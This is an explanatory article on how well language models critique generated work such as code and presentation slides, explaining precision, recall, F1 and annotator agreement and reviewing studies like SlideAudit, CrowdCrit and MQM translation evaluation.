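# How reliably language models critique generated work, and what expert-built taxonomies and rubrics add

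## What a critique is and how its quality is measured

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can critique work as well as produce it. A critique is a statement of what is wrong with a piece of work, such as a slide or computer code, often with the location of the flaw and a proposed repair. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reported that by October 2025 OpenAI's automatic code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. Whether it makes sense to rely on such critiques depends on how often they are right and whether the repairs work. It also matters how much a model's critiques improve when it is given expert-made lists of flaws, scoring criteria and marked-up examples.

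### Detecting, locating and fixing

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model trained to review ChatGPT's answers. One task asked for a function that opens only files inside a certain folder. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with the folder's name. CriticGPT quoted that line, explained that files in another folder whose name starts the same way would also pass, and suggested a function that compares the paths properly. The critique therefore detected a flaw, located it and proposed a fix. A model can do any one of these and fail at the others.

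Early work found a gap between finding mistakes and fixing them. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) showed that models were poor at finding the mistake in a chain of reasoning, even when the mistake was indisputable. When the researchers supplied its location, results improved across five reasoning tasks. Those models are now old, and although *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) still calls location the binding constraint, it cites Tyen and colleagues for the claim and does not retest it. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) describes a similar gap in school mathematics, where models that solve word problems well struggle to find the first wrong step in a student's solution.

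A model can also be good at locating errors without being good at judging whether an error exists. In *Solver to System* (2026), models saw the same scientific simulation in several forms, such as code, mathematics and a verbal description, one of which the researchers had corrupted. Newer Qwen models of roughly the same size as older ones were better at naming the corrupted form once they had noticed a conflict, but they did not raise fewer false alarms. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) tested models on pairs of medical notes that differed in one sentence, which was wrong in one note and right in the other. Models often declared both notes faulty. Even in those failures, on one English test set, they cited the erroneous sentence in the faulty note 69% of the time, against 12.6% for a random pick, so they could often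 find the relevant sentence but not tell whether it was wrong.

A critic's location score depends on whether undetected errors count. If a critic detects 50 of 100 errors and correctly locates 40 of those, its location score is 80% when only detected errors count and 40% when all errors do. *MMPCBench* (2026), a test of whether models object to flawed inputs, scores the steps after detection only on errors that the model detected, while *RPCBench* (2026), a similar test built on requests for recommendations, gives zero points for location whenever the model failed to detect the error. *MMPCBench* also counts an error as undetected if the model corrects it without mentioning it.

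Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, ask that a critique be constructive as well as accurate and complete. In their example of a faulty video caption, "The man is not wearing white" correctly identifies the error but doesn't tell whoever rewrites the caption what to put instead. "The man is wearing black, not white" gives them the correction. Even a constructive critique only proposes a fix, which someone still has to apply and check.

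### Critics and judges

A critic is a model asked to name flaws, while a judge is a model asked to give a score, a yes/no verdict or a choice between two outputs. The same model can do both, and the literature often uses one word for both roles. *CriticBench* (2024), for instance, measures "critique" by whether a model correctly classifies a whole answer as right or wrong, so it tests judges.

A model's ability to pick the better of two answers is weak evidence that it can critique them well, since guessing would be right half the time. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models' explanations for their choices with explanations by people. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly, its critique was still flawed in 26.10% of cases, compared with 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one example, a model chose the better of two answers about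 the French Revolution, praised its structure and said both answers were factually correct, but the human reviewer had rejected the other answer because it contained historical errors. The percentages are rough because a language model matched the explanations, and the researchers validated that method on only 49 hand-labelled cases. "Flawed" also includes critiques that were true but focused on trivial points.

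### Taxonomies, rubrics and annotated datasets

Experts can pass on what they know about flaws in several forms. One is a taxonomy, which lists and defines the kinds of flaw that can occur in a whole class of work. A taxonomy of slide flaws might include "occluded content", defined as important information that another element covers. The entry applies to slides in general and doesn't indicate whether a particular slide has the flaw.

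A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring one output or one task. For a slide about quarterly sales, the criteria might be that the title states the main finding and that the chart gives its units. Many rubrics use yes/no questions, while others award points. *RPCBench*, for example, gives two points for the exact cause of an error and one for a related but imprecise explanation. A rubric can include criteria that matter only for the task at hand, which a general taxonomy would not list.

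An annotated dataset is a collection of works in which people have marked the flaws or written critiques. Researchers can train a model on some of the annotated works or show them to it as examples, and hold back others as an answer key for judging the model's critiques. Annotators usually apply a taxonomy they are given, so weaknesses in its definitions carry over into the labels.

### Precision, recall and F1

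Suppose annotators have labelled four flaws on a slide: pale text on a pale background, a chart that covers part of the title, a footnote too small to read, and a text box out of line with its neighbours. A critic reports five flaws. Three of them match the labels for the pale text, the covered title and the small footnote. The other two, too many colours and a missing visual hierarchy, match none of the labels. The critic misses the misaligned text box.

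Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real according to the labels, here 3/5 = 0.60. Recall is the share of labelled flaws that the critic reports, here 3/4 = 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a critic cannot get a good F1 by perfecting one and neglecting the other. We can compare some cruder critics on the same slide, assuming the taxonomy has twenty categories.

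| Critic | Reported | Matching | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The critic above | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Reports all twenty categories | 20 | 4 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Reports one certain flaw | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Reports nothing | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 by convention |

Suppose a slide has four flaws. A critic that catches all four but makes twenty complaints is useless, because the reader must still work out which four are true. Reporting nothing wastes no one's time but leaves all the flaws on the slide. It is the right response when a slide has no flaws, but a critic gets credit for it only if the test set includes such slides.

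Real critics sit between these extremes and can move along the scale. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques catch more bugs and also contain more invented bugs and nitpicks. What the best balance is depends on who pays for the mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues write the value of reporting a possible flaw as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

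Suppose catching a real flaw early saves ten minutes, checking any report takes two, and a false alarm wastes another three. At a precision of 0.60, the average report saves 2.8 minutes. At 0.20, it wastes 2.4 minutes, and a sensible user would switch the critic off. For this reason, Trębacz and colleagues accepted lower recall for higher precision in the reviewer they gave to programmers. For automatic checks during a model's training, they recommend favoring recall, because a missed error does more harm there than a false alarm. F1 weights precision and recall equally, which may not suit either case.

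F1 is also hard to interpret without a baseline, whatever the model. Zhang and Beheshti note that if half of all notes contain an error, a model that flags every note has a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 1.00, which gives an F1 of 0.67. This matches the slide critic's score above, even though the model hasn't distinguished between any of the notes. They therefore counted how often a model got both notes in a pair right, which coin-flipping achieves 25% of the time. Of the 15 open-weight models they tested, all of modest size, 13 averaged below 25%. On one test set, the three models with the highest F1 were the three worst at telling the notes apart. GPT-5 mini, the only proprietary model they ran, got 42.3% of pairs right on the one set where they tried it, so the failure may not extend to the strongest systems.

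Macro F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over categories. Suppose that across a large set of slides a critic catches 72 of 90 contrast flaws with 18 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.80. It also catches 1 of 5 clashes of visual style with 4 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.20. Macro F1 is 0.50, while pooling the counts from both categories before calculating F1 gives 0.77. Macro F1 is the better guide to whether a critic covers the whole taxonomy, but a handful of rare cases can change it substantially.

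These measures assume that we can tell whether a reported flaw matches a labelled one, which is harder when critiques are free text. *The Critique of Critique* (2024) proposes breaking a critique into small units of information and scoring those. According to *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024), precision in this method measures whether each unit is factual, and recall measures how much of a reference critique written by GPT-4 the units cover. A true remark that the reference omits therefore doesn't lower precision, though it would count as a false alarm against a fixed set of labels. The complaint about too many colours, for example, may have been correct even though it matched no label.

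### Scoring the location

For images, the usual measure of location is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the predicted and labelled boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. If the footnote's labelled box is 400 pixels wide and 100 high, and the critic draws a box of the same size 200 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 20,000 square pixels and the total area is 60,000, so the IoU is 0.33. A reader would probably still find the footnote from that box, so a low IoU does not always mean the box is useless.

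Studies often compute IoU only for flaws that the critic has named correctly, as *SlideAudit* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does for its collection of labelled slides. The score then measures how well the critic locates the flaws it found and excludes those it missed.

### When people disagree

Labels come from people, and people disagree about design. Raw agreement overstates how much they have in common, because two raters who both flag very little will agree on most slides by accident. Kappa corrects for this. Suppose two raters each flag 20% of slides as cluttered and give the same verdict on 80% of slides. If they flagged at random, both would flag 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of slides and both would pass 0.80 × 0.80 = 64%, so chance alone yields agreement of 0.68. Then

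kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

Zero means agreement no better than chance and one means perfect agreement. Cohen's kappa is the version for two raters. Fleiss' kappa handles more.

A kappa of 0.375 can arise when two raters each flag 20 of 100 slides but have only 10 of those slides in common. If we use the first rater's labels as the answer key and score the second rater as we would a model, her precision, recall and F1 are all 0.50, even though she may be an excellent designer. A model that also scores 0.50 has done as well as she has, and one that scores much higher has perhaps learned the first rater's taste. We therefore shouldn't assume that 1.00 is the right standard for scores against such labels, and we can't read an F1 of 0.60 as "wrong 40% of the time" without knowing how people would score on the same test.

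*SlideAudit* reports low agreement among its annotators on slide flaws, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.26. A majority vote removes some of the noise, but it also discards any real flaw that only one careful annotator noticed, so a model that reports the flaw is penalised. Giving raters something specific to look for can also help. McAleese and colleagues found that people comparing critiques agreed more when they had a description of a known bug.

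### Why critique matters for oversight

Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let people supervise AI work they cannot fully check unaided. Critique is useful for this because checking a specific complaint is often easier than finding the flaw. A programmer who would never have spotted the faulty folder check can test it in a minute once someone points to the line. How much critique helps, however, depends on the quality of the critic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes, from earlier work, that larger models write better critiques but also produce work that is harder to criticise, so better critics do not guarantee that oversight keeps pace.

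### Kinds of evidence

Seven kinds of study provide evidence about how reliable critics are. Comparisons with labelled works measure how closely a model matches the annotators, but the labels also reflect the annotators' disagreements. Planting flaws removes doubt about whether a flaw exists, but planted flaws may differ from natural ones. The bugs that McAleese and colleagues had people insert were on average more severe and harder to spot than natural ones. Comparisons with experts' critiques show whether a model raises the points a professional would. Researchers test what a rubric contributes by changing it while keeping the same judge, and what annotated critiques contribute by adding them as examples or training data. Tests of fixes evaluate the proposed repair or the repaired work. Studies of people who use critics measure whether those people catch more flaws and how often false reports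 mislead them.

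## How experts listed slide flaws and how people labelled them

When Zhang and colleagues began work on SlideAudit, lists of design flaws already existed for general graphics, websites and app screens. Slides raise different problems because an audience sees them in sequence, often with animation, and may read them again later without the speaker. The researchers therefore wrote a taxonomy for slides with the help of design students and a professor. They then paid online crowdworkers, who needed no design training, to use it to label the flaws in 2,400 slides.

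### From 14 categories to 27

The research team wrote the first draft in three internal workshops. It had 14 categories in three groups: layout and organization, text formatting, and multimedia. The team then recruited 16 design students (seven in the final stage of an undergraduate degree and nine studying for a master's) and one professor with more than 30 years in the field. The students were less experienced than the word "expert" suggests, but all of them had a lot of practice making and critiquing slides.

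The students worked through a guide that introduced the broad groups before the individual categories, then practised on slides where the researchers had already marked the flaws. Next, they looked for or made slides that an imaginary automatic checker might get wrong. Some had "cleverly hidden flaws", and others could trigger a false alarm, such as a slide with a title placed off-centre on purpose. Finally, they commented on missing categories and unclear definitions. For example, they objected to the term "Visual Overload or Underuse", which covers two opposite problems.

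Two researchers independently sorted these comments into themes, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, and then settled their differences. That figure measures agreement about what the students had written, and agreement about the slides themselves was much lower.

The professor shifted the focus from the slide maker's mistakes to what the audience perceives, which led the team to tie each category to a principle of perception. Most were Gestalt principles, which describe how people see separate shapes as groups. The principle of proximity is that people see things that are close together as belonging together, so clutter makes it hard to see which elements form a group. Misalignment violates continuity, the tendency of the eye to follow a line. The principles help explain why something is a flaw, but they aren't enough to determine whether a particular slide has it, because they don't specify, for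 example, how many pixels out of line a text box must be to count as misaligned.

Seven of the draft categories survived unchanged, seven changed, and 13 were new. The resulting 27 categories fall into five groups: composition and layout, typography, color, imagery, and animation and interaction. Eight of them can't be judged from a single still image, because three concern the whole presentation and five concern animations or transitions. The remaining 19 are the ones the researchers used in their tests. Six of those are:

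| Category | What counts as the flaw | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of visual hierarchy | Nothing stands out as the most important content | Figure-ground |
| Cluttered layout | Too many visual elements overwhelm the viewer | Proximity |
| Excessive text density | There is too much text for a presentation | Proximity |
| Misaligned elements | Text boxes or images don't line up consistently | Continuity |
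| Insufficient contrast | Text and background colors are too similar to read easily | Figure-ground |
| Inconsistent visual style | Styles clash, such as flat icons beside realistic images | Similarity |

The team had to distinguish clutter from excessive text more clearly. A slide with a single 200-word paragraph on an empty background has few elements, so it isn't cluttered, but it has far too much text for a talk. A slide with twelve icons, three charts and hardly any words is cluttered without having too much text. The draft had no category for text density, so an annotator would have had to call the first slide cluttered or leave it unmarked. Annotators could select both flaws when a slide had both.

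Other categories still overlapped, although the researchers wanted them to be mutually exclusive. "Low-quality or distorted images" includes stretched pictures, while "improper image scaling or size" includes pictures resized out of proportion. Two annotators who notice the same stretched photograph could reasonably choose different categories, and their votes would not count together.

The researchers later checked the list for gaps by going through criticisms from language models that fitted none of the categories. They found no new kind of design flaw. This is mildly reassuring, but the check could only reveal missing flaws that the models were able to detect.

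### The slides and the annotators

The dataset starts from 600 slides, with 200 each from a public collection of government presentations, presentations shared publicly on Google Slides, and slides generated by Google's Gemini model. The researchers then used fixed rules to make three altered versions of each slide. In the first, they changed something inside an element, for example by centering left-aligned text or shifting part of a chart. In the second, they moved or resized whole elements, sometimes making them overlap. In the third, they changed the size, weight or spacing of the text. With the originals, this makes 2,400 slides but only 600 independent designs.

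Annotators came from Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, and needed a bachelor's degree and some experience of design or of making slides. After a tutorial and practice, they took a quiz on ten slides with obvious flaws and had to answer every question correctly. 122 people dropped out before finishing the tutorial or passing the quiz, and the researchers rejected 15 who completed the work. The 145 accepted annotators each labelled 50 slides, taking 79 minutes on average. That is at most about a minute and a half per slide to consider 19 categories and, for nine of them, to draw a box around the flaw.

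Three people labelled each slide, and a flaw counted as present if at least two of them selected it. Even if a script had pushed a title out of line, the slide got a "misaligned elements" label only if at least two people selected that flaw. About 689 slides (28.7%) ended up with no labelled flaw, which is more than the number of unaltered slides, so some alterations evidently went unnoticed or did no harm.

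On average, a slide had 1.37 labelled flaws. About a third had exactly one, and 7.6% had four or more. The most common flaws were occluded content, on 15.5% of slides, and inappropriate font size, on 15.2%. Inconsistent visual style appeared on only 0.75%, or 18 slides, so a model's score in that category is based on very few cases. Zhang and colleagues report that composition and layout flaws appeared on 70.5% of slides, typography flaws on 43.0%, color flaws on 13.7% and imagery flaws on 9.6%. These figures add up to the average of 1.37 flaws per slide, so they are probably counts of flaws per 100 slides, not shares of slides. If so, composition and layout flaws account for about half of all the labels.

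### What a majority label means

The annotators' Fleiss' kappa was low, at 0.26, close to the 0.29 that the researchers cite for UICrit, a dataset of critiques of app screens. To see what a majority vote does at this level of agreement, suppose three annotators check 1,000 slides for one flaw, and each selects it on 100 of them.

| Annotators who select the flaw | Slides | Majority label |
|---|---|---|
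| Three | 15 | Present |
| Two | 55 | Present |
| One | 145 | Absent |
| None | 785 | Absent |

Any two annotators agree on 86.7% of slides on average, against 82% by chance alone, which gives a kappa of 0.26.

By majority vote, the flaw is present on 70 slides, which is close to the actual average of 7.2% per category. On 55 of those 70, only two of the three annotators selected it. On another 145 slides, one annotator marked the flaw and the vote discarded it. Annotators were instructed to mark only what they were confident about, which makes it more likely that the discarded marks included real flaws.

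A "present" label is therefore fair evidence that ordinary viewers can see the flaw, but an "absent" label is weaker evidence that the slide is fine.

The example also gives a rough human baseline. A typical annotator scored against the majority labels has a precision of 0.52, a recall of 0.74 and an F1 of 0.61, even though her own vote helped decide those labels. The best model setup in the study scored 0.58 on the full dataset. The comparison is loose because the counts are invented and real agreement surely differs between categories, but it suggests that much of the gap between a model's score and 1.00 comes from the labels.

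### How professional translators label errors

One response is to have professionals apply the list. This can be tested in translation, where professionals share an error typology called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Evaluators choose the error types they need from its large set. A definition of MQM on the website of W3C, the web standards organization, has eight main branches, including accuracy, fluency, terminology and style.

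In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators apply a version of MQM to news translations from English into German and from Chinese into English. Six translators for each language pair compared ten sets of translations by people and machines, with three translators checking each segment. They highlighted each error and gave it a category. Accuracy errors, for instance, include omissions, additions and mistranslations. When one stretch of text had several errors of equal severity, they had to choose the category that came first in the list. A rule like this would have prevented the split vote over the stretched photograph.

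Translators also rated how much each error mattered. A major error could mislead the reader or is in a prominent place. A minor error is noticeable but doesn't change the meaning. A "neutral" remark records the reviewer's own preference. Each major error adds 5 points to the score, and each minor error adds 1, except for minor punctuation errors, which add 0.1. Neutral remarks add nothing, and a hopelessly garbled segment scores 25. Lower scores are better. A sentence with a major mistranslation, a minor awkward phrase and a misplaced quotation mark would score 5 + 1 + 0.1 = 6.1.

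Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and settled on 5 because it gave stable rankings of translation systems while still distinguishing between them. They dropped the "critical" level that many versions of MQM include, because they expected its boundary with "major" to be highly subjective. The translation company Unbabel kept that level in the evaluations for *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022), with weights of 1, 5 and 10.

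Weighting errors by severity makes a large difference to the result. In the English–German texts, punctuation accounted for 20.3% of all errors, but only 0.2% of those punctuation errors were major. The slide labels are plain counts that ignore severity, so a slightly small footnote counts as much as an unreadable title. They also have no equivalent of the neutral remark, which lets a reviewer express a matter of taste without calling it an error.

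Freitag and colleagues report no kappa, so it's hard to say whether the translators agreed more than the slide annotators. They instead compare how severe each translator was overall. For English–German, individual averages ranged from 15% below the group's mean to 23% above it, and for Chinese–English from 29% below to 26% above. But two people can reach similar totals by marking different errors. One of the English–German translators marked fewer accuracy errors than average but used the "awkward style" category more, while another hardly used it.

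There is better evidence from translation that professionals and crowdworkers judge work differently. Freitag and colleagues had both groups rate translations on the same simple scale from 0 to 6. Professionals ranked the two human translations from Chinese first and second among the ten versions, while crowdworkers ranked them second and seventh. Professionals who used only this scale ranked the systems in much the same order as professionals who marked errors with MQM. The raters' expertise therefore seems to have mattered more than the error list for ranking systems, although the list separated systems of similar quality more clearly. Freitag and colleagues did not have crowdworkers use MQM, which would have been the closest parallel to the slide labels.

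### Human critics with an expert list

Research on design feedback from before language models does cover that case. *Structuring, Aggregating, and Evaluating Crowdsourced Design Critique* (Luther, Tolentino and colleagues, 2015) presents CrowdCrit, a system that collects critiques of posters and other graphics from crowdworkers. In an early trial, the researchers asked workers for open-ended feedback. They considered feedback good if it drew on a design concept, was specific and suggested an action, and only five of 65 responses met that standard.

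They then drew up a list of 70 statements from design textbooks, grouped under seven principles such as readability, balance and simplicity. The statements include both praise and complaints, and most come with a general remedy. For example, the remedy for "Too much text" is to cut the text down to the essential message. Workers choose a statement and mark the relevant part of the design, and they can add a comment.

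In the first of their three studies, 14 crowdworkers and three professional designers critiqued the same three posters using this list of 70 statements. The professionals barely agreed with one another. Their kappa ranged from −0.05 to 0.20 depending on the poster, compared with 0.04 to 0.09 for the crowdworkers. On each poster, the professionals made 21 to 24 critiques between them using 18 to 20 different statements, so they rarely picked the same one. They may just have had different priorities, since each made only seven or eight critiques per poster, and they wouldn't necessarily have rejected each other's points. Still, this gives little reason to expect that professional designers would have labelled the slides much more consistently.

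Luther and colleagues then counted how many of the professionals' points the crowdworkers had also raised. A single worker matched 6–8% of them on average. Together, the 14 workers matched 60%, 55% and 45% on the three posters, while 14 randomly picked sets of four statements matched 57%, 52% and 30%. Fourteen such sets should cover about 56% of any list of statements, so most of the crowd's coverage came from the number of statements they picked. But the workers did better than chance in reaching their coverage with only 25 to 33 different statements per poster, when random picking would use about 39.

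A later study tested whether the critiques improved the work. Eighteen designers in an online poster contest each submitted a draft. Half then received CrowdCrit feedback, and half received a short message telling them they were on the right track. Designers with CrowdCrit feedback said they had noticed more problems, made more changes and ended up with a better design. Independent raters who had passed a design quiz compared the drafts with the final posters and found no significant difference between the groups on nine of ten measures, including overall quality. On the tenth, simplicity, the designers with the generic message improved more. With nine designers in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it shows that designers can't reliably judge whether feedback improved their work.

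That matters for the most direct test of expert lists, *Almost an Expert* (Yuan, Luther and colleagues, 2016), because it relied on designers' opinions. Fifteen students submitted designs for a weather dashboard, and 36 online workers critiqued them. Twelve of the workers counted as experts because they had both a design degree and professional experience, and the other 24 counted as novices. The researchers gave some workers in each group a rubric from the course instructors and let the others write freely. The rubric listed eight design principles for the assignment, such as "Needs a clear visual hierarchy", and workers used it to start their critiques, not to score the designs. The students then rated how helpful each critique was from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written it or whether the writer had the rubric. The averages below are adjusted for the students' grades and the workers'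 vocabulary.

| Critics | Without rubric | With rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5.76 | 6.69 |
| Experts | 6.79 | 7.00 |

The rubric raised the novices' average by a statistically significant 0.93 points, to within 0.10 points of experts who worked without it. The experts gained only 0.21 points from the rubric. Yuan and colleagues conclude that rubrics help novices more than experts, but their test for such a difference was not significant (p = 0.25). The study also does not establish that novices with a rubric are as good as experts, because the data are compatible with experts scoring more than a point higher.

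Part of the gain may also come from the rubric's wording. When a worker chose a principle, the students saw the instructors' description of it as part of the critique, so even a weak comment came with a well-written sentence. Students also rated critiques with a positive tone higher, and these were more common with the rubric, although one student said positive comments "weren't helpful at all". The instructors had written this rubric for one assignment, and Krause, Garncarz and colleagues point out in *Critique style guide* that rubrics need experts to write them and may not work for other kinds of design.

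Experts without the rubric justified their critiques more often than novices who had it. Among critiques that students had rated 9 or 10, Yuan and colleagues found that about half of the experts' gave a strong reason for the problem or the suggested change, compared with about a fifth of the novices'. One expert, for example, recommended replacing "3 weeks" with actual dates so that users would have less to work out. A novice with the rubric suggested a darker grid for "a more natural and polished look", which leaves the student to figure out why a darker grid would help.

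## How well models find flaws in labelled slides

Zhang and colleagues used the labels as an answer key to test three language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Newer models have replaced all three, so their scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do. The experiment is still useful because the researchers gave the same models different amounts of expert knowledge about the same slides.

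### The test

The researchers drew 50 slides with at most one labelled flaw, 100 with two or three, and 50 with four or more, because a random sample would have contained few bad slides. In the full collection, these groups make up 64%, 28% and 8%. The models therefore had more flaws to find than in a random sample, and fewer clean slides on which to raise false alarms.

Each model reviewed every slide with four prompts. The first contained only a request for design flaws. The second added four headings to consider: layout, typography, color and visual elements. The third listed all 19 categories with definitions, and the model had to identify which were present. The fourth added computed measurements of the slide, such as the contrast between text and background. The models saw the slide either as an image alone or as an image with a list of its objects and their positions. All prompts included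 an instruction not to invent problems on a good slide.

With the first two prompts, the models described flaws in their own words. A separate language model then matched each reported flaw to the closest of the 19 categories and discarded any that fitted none. With the other two prompts, the models chose directly from the categories.

The table gives macro F1 over the 19 categories for all 24 combinations.

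| Prompt | Input | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | Image | 0.492 | 0.515 | 0.476 |
| No guidance | Image and object list | 0.519 | 0.531 | 0.476 |
| Four headings | Image | 0.518 | 0.543 | 0.586 |
| Four headings | Image and object list | 0.514 | 0.554 | 0.584 |
| Definitions | Image | 0.589 | 0.587 | 0.634 |
| Definitions | Image and object list | 0.612 | 0.604 | 0.655 |
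| Definitions and measurements | Image | 0.568 | 0.568 | 0.616 |
| Definitions and measurements | Image and object list | 0.583 | 0.597 | 0.631 |

Small differences in this table mean little. The rarest flaw, inconsistent visual style, probably appears on only two or three of the 200 slides. If a model's F1 in that category changes by 0.5, its macro F1 changes by 0.026, more than the gap between Claude and Gemini in most rows. The gains from adding the definitions are larger, at 0.073 to 0.179 with the object list, and appear for all three models.

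Zhang and colleagues also ran GPT-4o three times and detected no difference between the runs. Their test would probably have caught a run that reported more flaws overall, but it could have missed runs that reported different flaws in equal numbers.

They then ran the best combination, GPT-4o with definitions and the object list, on all 2,400 slides. Its F1 fell from 0.655 to 0.578. Some decline in precision was likely, because the full collection has fewer flaws per slide, so false alarms make up a larger share of the reports. But recall also fell, from 0.645 to 0.577. This may be because people notice only the clearest flaws on a very bad slide, and those are also the easiest for a model to find.

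### Headings and definitions

With the object list, GPT-4o scored 0.476 without guidance, 0.584 with the four headings and 0.655 with the definitions. About 60% of the gain came from telling the model to look at layout, typography, color and visuals, which takes no expert knowledge of slides.

The headings made a large difference only to GPT-4o, while the definitions helped all three models. Claude gained nothing from the headings (−0.005) and 0.098 from the definitions. Gemini gained 0.023 from the headings and 0.050 from the definitions.

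Most of the improvement was in precision. The scores below are again for the image with the object list.

| Model | Precision without guidance | Precision with definitions | Recall without guidance | Recall with definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.533 | 0.629 | 0.575 | 0.600 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.540 | 0.646 | 0.528 | 0.586 |
| GPT-4o | 0.455 | 0.668 | 0.500 | 0.645 |

Claude, for example, found hardly any more of the labelled flaws when given the definitions, but a larger share of its complaints matched a label. A critic can improve in this way by getting better at recognizing flaws or by learning which complaints the annotators were likely to make.

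### What else the models were told

The prompt with the definitions also told the models how readily to report some flaws. Zhang and colleagues described occluded content as "very common" and inconsistent visual style as "extremely rare", and told the models to report inconsistent style only if they were completely sure. They advised caution about irrelevant images because the annotators usually paid little attention to what images showed, and about excessive text because people were reading the slides on a laptop.

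The prompt even changed the definition of one flaw. The taxonomy counts text as a flaw if it is too small to read, but the prompt told the models to ignore text that was small throughout the slide and report only inconsistent sizes. This may well have matched what the annotators did, so a model that follows the instruction gets a better score. But its advice is worse, because a slide set entirely in tiny type is still hard to read from the back of a room.

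The researchers evidently wrote these hints after looking at the labels. If those included the labels of the 200 test slides, the hints gave the models some information about the answers.

Another problem for the comparison is that a model matched the free-text complaints to the taxonomy's categories. When the researchers matched 36 responses by hand, Cohen's kappa between their matches and the model's was 0.68, which is good but leaves room for error. Most disagreements came from vague complaints, such as one about an "awkward" image placement, or from complaints outside the taxonomy, such as grammar mistakes. The model also had to assign each complaint to a single category, so a critic that wrote that a photograph was stretched and far too large would get credit for one flaw even if the annotators had marked two.

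A critic that chose from the list of categories didn't face these losses, so part of the gain from the definitions may come from using the annotators' vocabulary. The gain from the headings is easier to interpret because both prompts in that comparison went through the same matching, although the headings may have led the models to use wording that was easier to match. To isolate what the experts' definitions add, the researchers would have needed another prompt with the definitions but no hints, and a way to score its answers in free text.

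### Why the measurements didn't help

For the fourth prompt, the researchers computed three kinds of information about each slide. A saliency map predicted where viewers would look first. A grouping algorithm listed the elements that people would probably see as belonging together. The researchers also measured the slide's overall colorfulness and the contrast ratio of each piece of text.

In all six comparisons, scores were 0.007 to 0.029 lower with the extra data than with the definitions alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models gave the extra data too much weight and reported flaws that weren't there.

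But the prompt also told the models that the data were mostly irrelevant and that the color measurements were not useful for finding flaws, so a model that followed the prompt had no reason to use them. Even good measurements might not have raised the score. A contrast ratio can show that text is hard to read, but the slide counts as flawed only if at least two annotators noticed. Most of the other categories have little to do with the three measurements, none of which would help a model tell, for instance, whether a photograph is relevant to the topic.

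### Lists and examples made for other designs

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether expert knowledge about other kinds of design would work as well. They gave GPT-4o the seven general principles from CrowdCrit, the poster-critique system described above, with a short explanation of each, and it scored 0.577. This test included the object list, so it should be compared with the scores for their own taxonomy with that list, which were 0.584 for the four headings and 0.655 for the full definitions. The paper instead compares it with 0.586, the score for the headings with the image alone. General principles for posters worked about as well as headings for slides, and the detailed definitions, with their hints, worked better than either.

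In another test, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 70 specific critique statements, and its score fell to 0.331, well below the 0.476 it scored with no guidance. They had generated the statements in the style of CrowdCrit's because Luther and colleagues had not released the full original list.

The researchers think the long prompt and varied wording led GPT-4o to report too many flaws. The form of the statements may also matter, because "too much text" is already a complaint, whereas a principle such as "balance" leaves the model to decide whether there is a problem. Given seventy complaints, the model may try to match each one to something in the slide. CrowdCrit's human critics had used such a list to pick out a few points per poster. The low score is therefore a reason for caution about pasting long lists of complaints into a prompt, but only weak evidence about the quality of the experts'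 original list.

The third test used UICrit, the dataset of app-screen critiques. For each slide, software found the eight app screens that looked most similar and showed GPT-4o the critiques of those screens as examples. GPT-4o scored 0.477, almost the same as with no guidance, so the critiques evidently didn't help it find the labelled flaws. The examples may have been poor matches, since even the most similar phone screen can look quite unlike a slide.

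### How good is an F1 of 0.655?

It isn't clear how the researchers calculated F1 within each category. The usual method calculates F1 only for the flaws, as in the examples at the start. Another method also calculates F1 for the "absent" answers and averages the two. Since most flaws are absent from most slides, this method gives a critic a lot of credit for reporting no flaws.

Suppose 9% of all the labels are "present" and a critic reports no flaws at all. Its "absent" answers are right 91% of the time and cover every absent flaw, so their precision is 0.91, their recall is 1.00 and their F1 is 0.953. For the "present" answers, all three scores are zero by convention. The averages are

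precision = (0.91 + 0) / 2 = 0.455

recall = (1.00 + 0) / 2 = 0.500

F1 = (0.953 + 0) / 2 = 0.476

These are exactly GPT-4o's scores without guidance. Its F1 was also the same with and without the object list, as it would be if GPT-4o had reported nothing either time.

The match may still be a coincidence. The 9% is an assumption, and it doesn't fit the way the researchers chose the slides. They included 100 slides with at least two flaws and another 50 with at least four, so the set must contain at least 400 flaws. That means at least 10.5% of the 3,800 labels (19 categories for each of 200 slides) must be "present". Going by the distribution in the full collection, the real figure should be about 13%, which would give a silent critic a precision of 0.435 and an F1 of 0.465. GPT-4o also must have reported flaws without guidance, since the researchers later used those complaints to write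 repair plans. If its score is that of a silent critic, the complaints must have been lost before the scoring.

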